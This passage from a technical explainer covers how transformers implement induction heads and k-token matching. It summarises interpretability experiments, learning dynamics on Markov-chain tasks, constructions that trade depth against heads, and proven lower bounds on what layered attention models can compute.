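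Virtual heads might still have mattered in total, even if each one was weak. To check, the team recorded all the attention weights and reran the model with those weights fixed. In the first rerun, they saved the heads' outputs but did not add them to the residual stream, so only the direct path contributed to the logits. In the second, they added the saved outputs, which included the effects of individual heads but not virtual ones. Each later run added longer paths. Virtual heads reduced the model's loss only slightly, and most of the total reduction came from individual heads in the second layer. Because the attention weights stayed fixed, the experiment did not measure the effects of query and key composition.

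Attention patterns alone would have been misleading about the previous-token head, because its purpose becomes clear only from how the second layer uses its output. Elhage and colleagues add that gradient-based methods could also miss its role. Once an induction head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to that token's key hardly affects the induction head's output.

### Three parts that have to work together

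Each half of the circuit is of little use without the other, which raises the question of how training produces both. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer attention-only models on a matching task. Each input showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters. The model had to give that character's label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model had to look up the right one in the input.

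Accuracy first stayed at about 50%, because the model had learned only to choose between the two labels in the input. It then rose abruptly to 99.99% just as induction heads formed. Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads. The strongest reached about 98% accuracy alone, but removing it lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the others together could replace it. The first layer had three previous-token heads, with many-to-many connections to the induction heads. Training with only one active head in the second layer also succeeded, but took a little longer.

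To find the cause of the abrupt change, the team clamped parts of the circuit. They fixed a step at its ideal behaviour from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. Supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern left the plateau and the sudden improvement in place. When they supplied the copied token as well, the improvement took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Further combinations led them to three parts:

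- attending to the previous token and copying it forward
- matching the query with the right key
- copying the label to the output

The loss falls smoothly or nearly smoothly when the model has to learn only the second or only the third part. A simple example shows why learning them together is different. Suppose three numbers a, b and c start at 0.1 and their product has to reach 1. The gradient for a is proportional to b · c, so a grows roughly a hundred times more slowly when b and c are 0.1 than when they are 1. All three therefore change very little for a long time, and then the growth of each speeds up the others.

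The experiments show that different changes to the data slow the learning of different parts, but not that the parts must form in a fixed order. With more kinds of characters, matching took longer to learn but copying didn't, and with more labels, copying took longer but matching didn't. Singh and colleagues also found noticeable value composition in their models, unlike in the small models described above.

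### What one layer can learn from a Markov chain

Induction heads match one token, but matching more tokens usually gives better predictions. Researchers study this with Markov processes. In a process of order k, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last k symbols. In the experiments described here, each sequence has its own newly drawn table of probabilities, so the model has to estimate the table from the text so far. The natural method is to find earlier places where the last k symbols occurred and count which symbols came next.

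A single layer can't do this well even for k = 1. Compare "0 1 0 1 0" with "1 1 0 0 0". In the first sequence, every 0 so far was followed by a 1, and in the second by another 0. But both contain three 0s and two 1s and end in 0, so a layer without positional information makes the same prediction for both. It can learn how frequent each symbol is, but not which symbol follows which. (If all sequences shared one table of order 1, the direct path could store it and no search would be necessary.)

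Positional information helps only on short enough inputs. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues prove that a one-layer model with H heads, d dimensions and p bits of precision can compute the counts for k = 3 almost exactly on sequences of length T only if

2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3

With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits, this rules out sequences of more than about 38,000 symbols. Feed-forward layers and layer normalisation don't change the bound.

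### Matching the last k tokens

With two layers, the obvious solution is to use k heads in the first layer. Head 1 copies the token one back, head 2 copies the token two back, and so on. The second-layer head then compares the current token and the k − 1 before it with the k tokens before each source. The score for each source is the number of tokens that agree times a constant. If the constant is 5 and k is 2, a complete match gets about 148 times the attention of a one-token match. Long inputs need a larger constant, since 300 one-token matches would together get more attention than one complete match.

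Depth can replace most of these heads. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues describe an attention-only model with one head per layer whose window doubles each time:

| After layer | Tokens known at position n |
|---|---|
| 1 | n, n − 1 |
| 2 | n to n − 3 |
| 3 | n to n − 7 |

In the second layer, for instance, the head divides its attention equally between position n and position n − 2, and writes the sum of the two vectors into unused coordinates. The model still has the vector for position n separately, so a later layer can recover the vector for position n − 2 by subtraction. Once the window covers k + 1 tokens, a final layer does the matching.

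The theorem gives the number of layers as log₂(k + 1), rounded up. This count seems to leave out the matching layer, since the formula gives one layer for k = 1 but the paper's construction uses two. With the matching layer included, k = 3 takes three layers and k = 7 takes four.

The paper also proves lower bounds for attention-only models, under an assumption about all layers before the last. Their attention may depend on position but not on which tokens are present. Let H₁, H₂ and so on be the numbers of heads in those layers. The last layer can't pick out exactly the complete k-token matches if

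(H₁ + 1)(H₂ + 1) … ≤ k − 2

The product can be read as a limit on how many tokens a position can keep separate. In each layer, the position can combine its own vector with one from each head, so this number grows by at most a factor of H + 1. In a two-layer model, k − 3 heads in the first layer are too few. With one head per layer, two layers are too few when k ≥ 4, and three are too few when k ≥ 6.

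The assumption has some support. When the team trained a two-layer model on processes of order 1, the first layer attended almost entirely to the previous position, whatever the tokens were. But for larger k, the attention depended more on the input. The bounds also apply to only one mechanism, so they don't rule out an attention-only model making the same predictions without finding complete matches in its last layer.

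### Why two layers can be enough for any k

The same team trained standard transformers with one head per layer and found that two layers could learn processes of order 4 and three layers could learn processes of order 8. Both orders exceed the limits above. But these models had feed-forward layers and layer normalisation, and the paper shows that normalisation in particular changes the problem.

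One head can store a whole context as a weighted sum. If its attention weights triple with each step back, the context "A then B" becomes 3 units of A and 1 unit of B. Each context gets a different vector. The difficulty lies in comparing these vectors with a dot product, as the four contexts of length 2 show for the query "A then B":

| Earlier context | Vector | Dot product with (3, 1) | After scaling to length 1 |
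|---|---|---|---|
| A then A | (4, 0) | 12 | 0.95 |
| A then B | (3, 1) | 10 | 1.00 |
| B then A | (1, 3) | 6 | 0.60 |
| B then B | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.32 |

Without normalisation, the head gives more attention to the wrong context because that context's vector is longer. When normalisation makes all the vectors the same length, the dot product is always largest for the identical context. The earlier example in which rescaling let one head compute XOR relied on the same effect.

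Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues build a three-layer model from this idea. The first layer stores the last k tokens up to each position, the second stores the k tokens before that position, and the third compares the two. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) puts the first two steps into one layer with two heads, and then proves that even one head per layer is enough, for any k. The known constructions compare as follows:

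| Components | Layers | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 2 | k, then 1 |
| Attention only | log₂(k + 1), rounded up, plus 1 | 1 |
| With feed-forward layers and normalisation | 3 | 1 |
| With feed-forward layers and normalisation | 2 | 2, then 1 |
| With feed-forward layers and normalisation | 2 | 1 |

So the 2025 theorem doesn't contradict the lower bounds, which apply only to models without these extra components. The number of bits of precision has to grow in proportion to k, in addition to the logarithm of the sequence length, because similar contexts get vectors that are closer together as k grows. For k = 8, the proof guarantees a difference of only about one part in 100 million between the best score and the next, so the head has to multiply its scores by a very large constant. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that gradient descent finds an induction head in a simplified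 model for k = 1, but has no such result for longer contexts.

### Choosing how far back to read

An ordinary induction head always copies the token just after a match. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) study a task in which the right distance varies. All sequences now share the same table of probabilities, but each has its own lag. If the lag is 1, each symbol depends on the one before it, and if it is 2, on the one two back. The model has to infer the lag from the sequence and then use the symbol at that distance.

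Suppose a symbol equals the one it depends on with probability 0.9, and the possible lags are 1 and 2. In "A B A B A", neighbouring symbols always differ and symbols two apart always agree, so a lag of 2 is far more likely. The next symbol therefore probably depends on the fourth symbol, B, rather than on the fifth, A, as it would with a lag of 1.

The paper constructs an attention-only model with three layers for this:

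1. At each position, a head divides its attention among the candidate lags in proportion to how probable each makes the current symbol. In the example, positions 3 to 5 each give 0.1 to lag 1 and 0.9 to lag 2.
2. The second layer has one head for each lag, and averages these shares over the sequence. The averages here are 0.1 and 0.9.
3. The last head uses the averages, multiplied by a constant, as its scores for the symbols at the corresponding distances. With a constant of 10, the symbol for lag 2 gets 99.97% of the attention.

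The ideal statistical method multiplies probabilities instead of averaging shares. It would put the odds in favor of lag 2 at 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1, so the two methods nearly agree here. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that in certain cases their method converges to the most likely lag as sequences get longer.

With five symbols and lags of up to 3, a model that counted what follows each possible context without using this structure would have to estimate 5⁴ = 625 probabilities from a single sequence. The constructed model avoids this because its weights already contain the shared table.

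Trained three-layer models matched the constructed one in accuracy and had similar attention patterns. Two-layer attention-only models failed, but this experimental result doesn't rule out suitable two-layer weights.

### A longer chain in a model of code

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) traced a circuit for completing docstrings in a four-layer attention-only model trained on text that included Python code. A docstring is a description inside a function, and it often lists the function's arguments in order. If a definition has the arguments "width, height, colour" and the docstring has already described width and height, the model should predict "colour" next.

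Plain induction isn't enough, because the tokens between the names in the definition differ from those in the docstring. Heads in the last layer attend to the right name in the definition and copy it, but finding that name takes three levels of composition. One head has different functions in different parts of the prompt. Another gets positional information from the causal mask. This is possible in principle because a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens gives the first token a smaller share as the text gets longer.

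### Limits on what depth can do

The lower bounds for k-token matching rely on an assumption about how the early layers attend. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a bound without such an assumption in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-layer Transformer*. Their task extends the two lookups of "the mother of Ann's teacher" to a longer chain of functions, all listed in the input. For any fixed L, a causal transformer with L layers can compose L functions in sequence only if its width grows as some power of the input length. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier. The proof again uses an imagined exchange of messages, now among several people, with the causal mask restricting who can learn from whom.

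Without the causal mask, a model could combine the functions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and finish in far fewer layers. Chen, Peng and Wu prove such a gap between models with and without the mask. A chain of induction lookups is easier for a causal model, because each lookup leads to an earlier position, where the next lookup could already have been done. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues cite constructions for such chains in which the depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of lookups.

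It is less clear how much depth helps with yes-or-no functions of n bits when vectors can be arbitrarily wide. Parity takes fewer heads with several layers, but the number needed in one layer is still manageable. Almost every function needs exponentially many heads in one layer, but nobody has yet found an explicit function that provably does and that a few layers can compute with few heads.

The argument that settled parity relies on threshold degree, which is at most n for any function of n bits, so it can't show that such a function needs more than n heads. Chains of induction lookups might require more, but the best proven lower bound for them grows only in proportion to the number of lookups.
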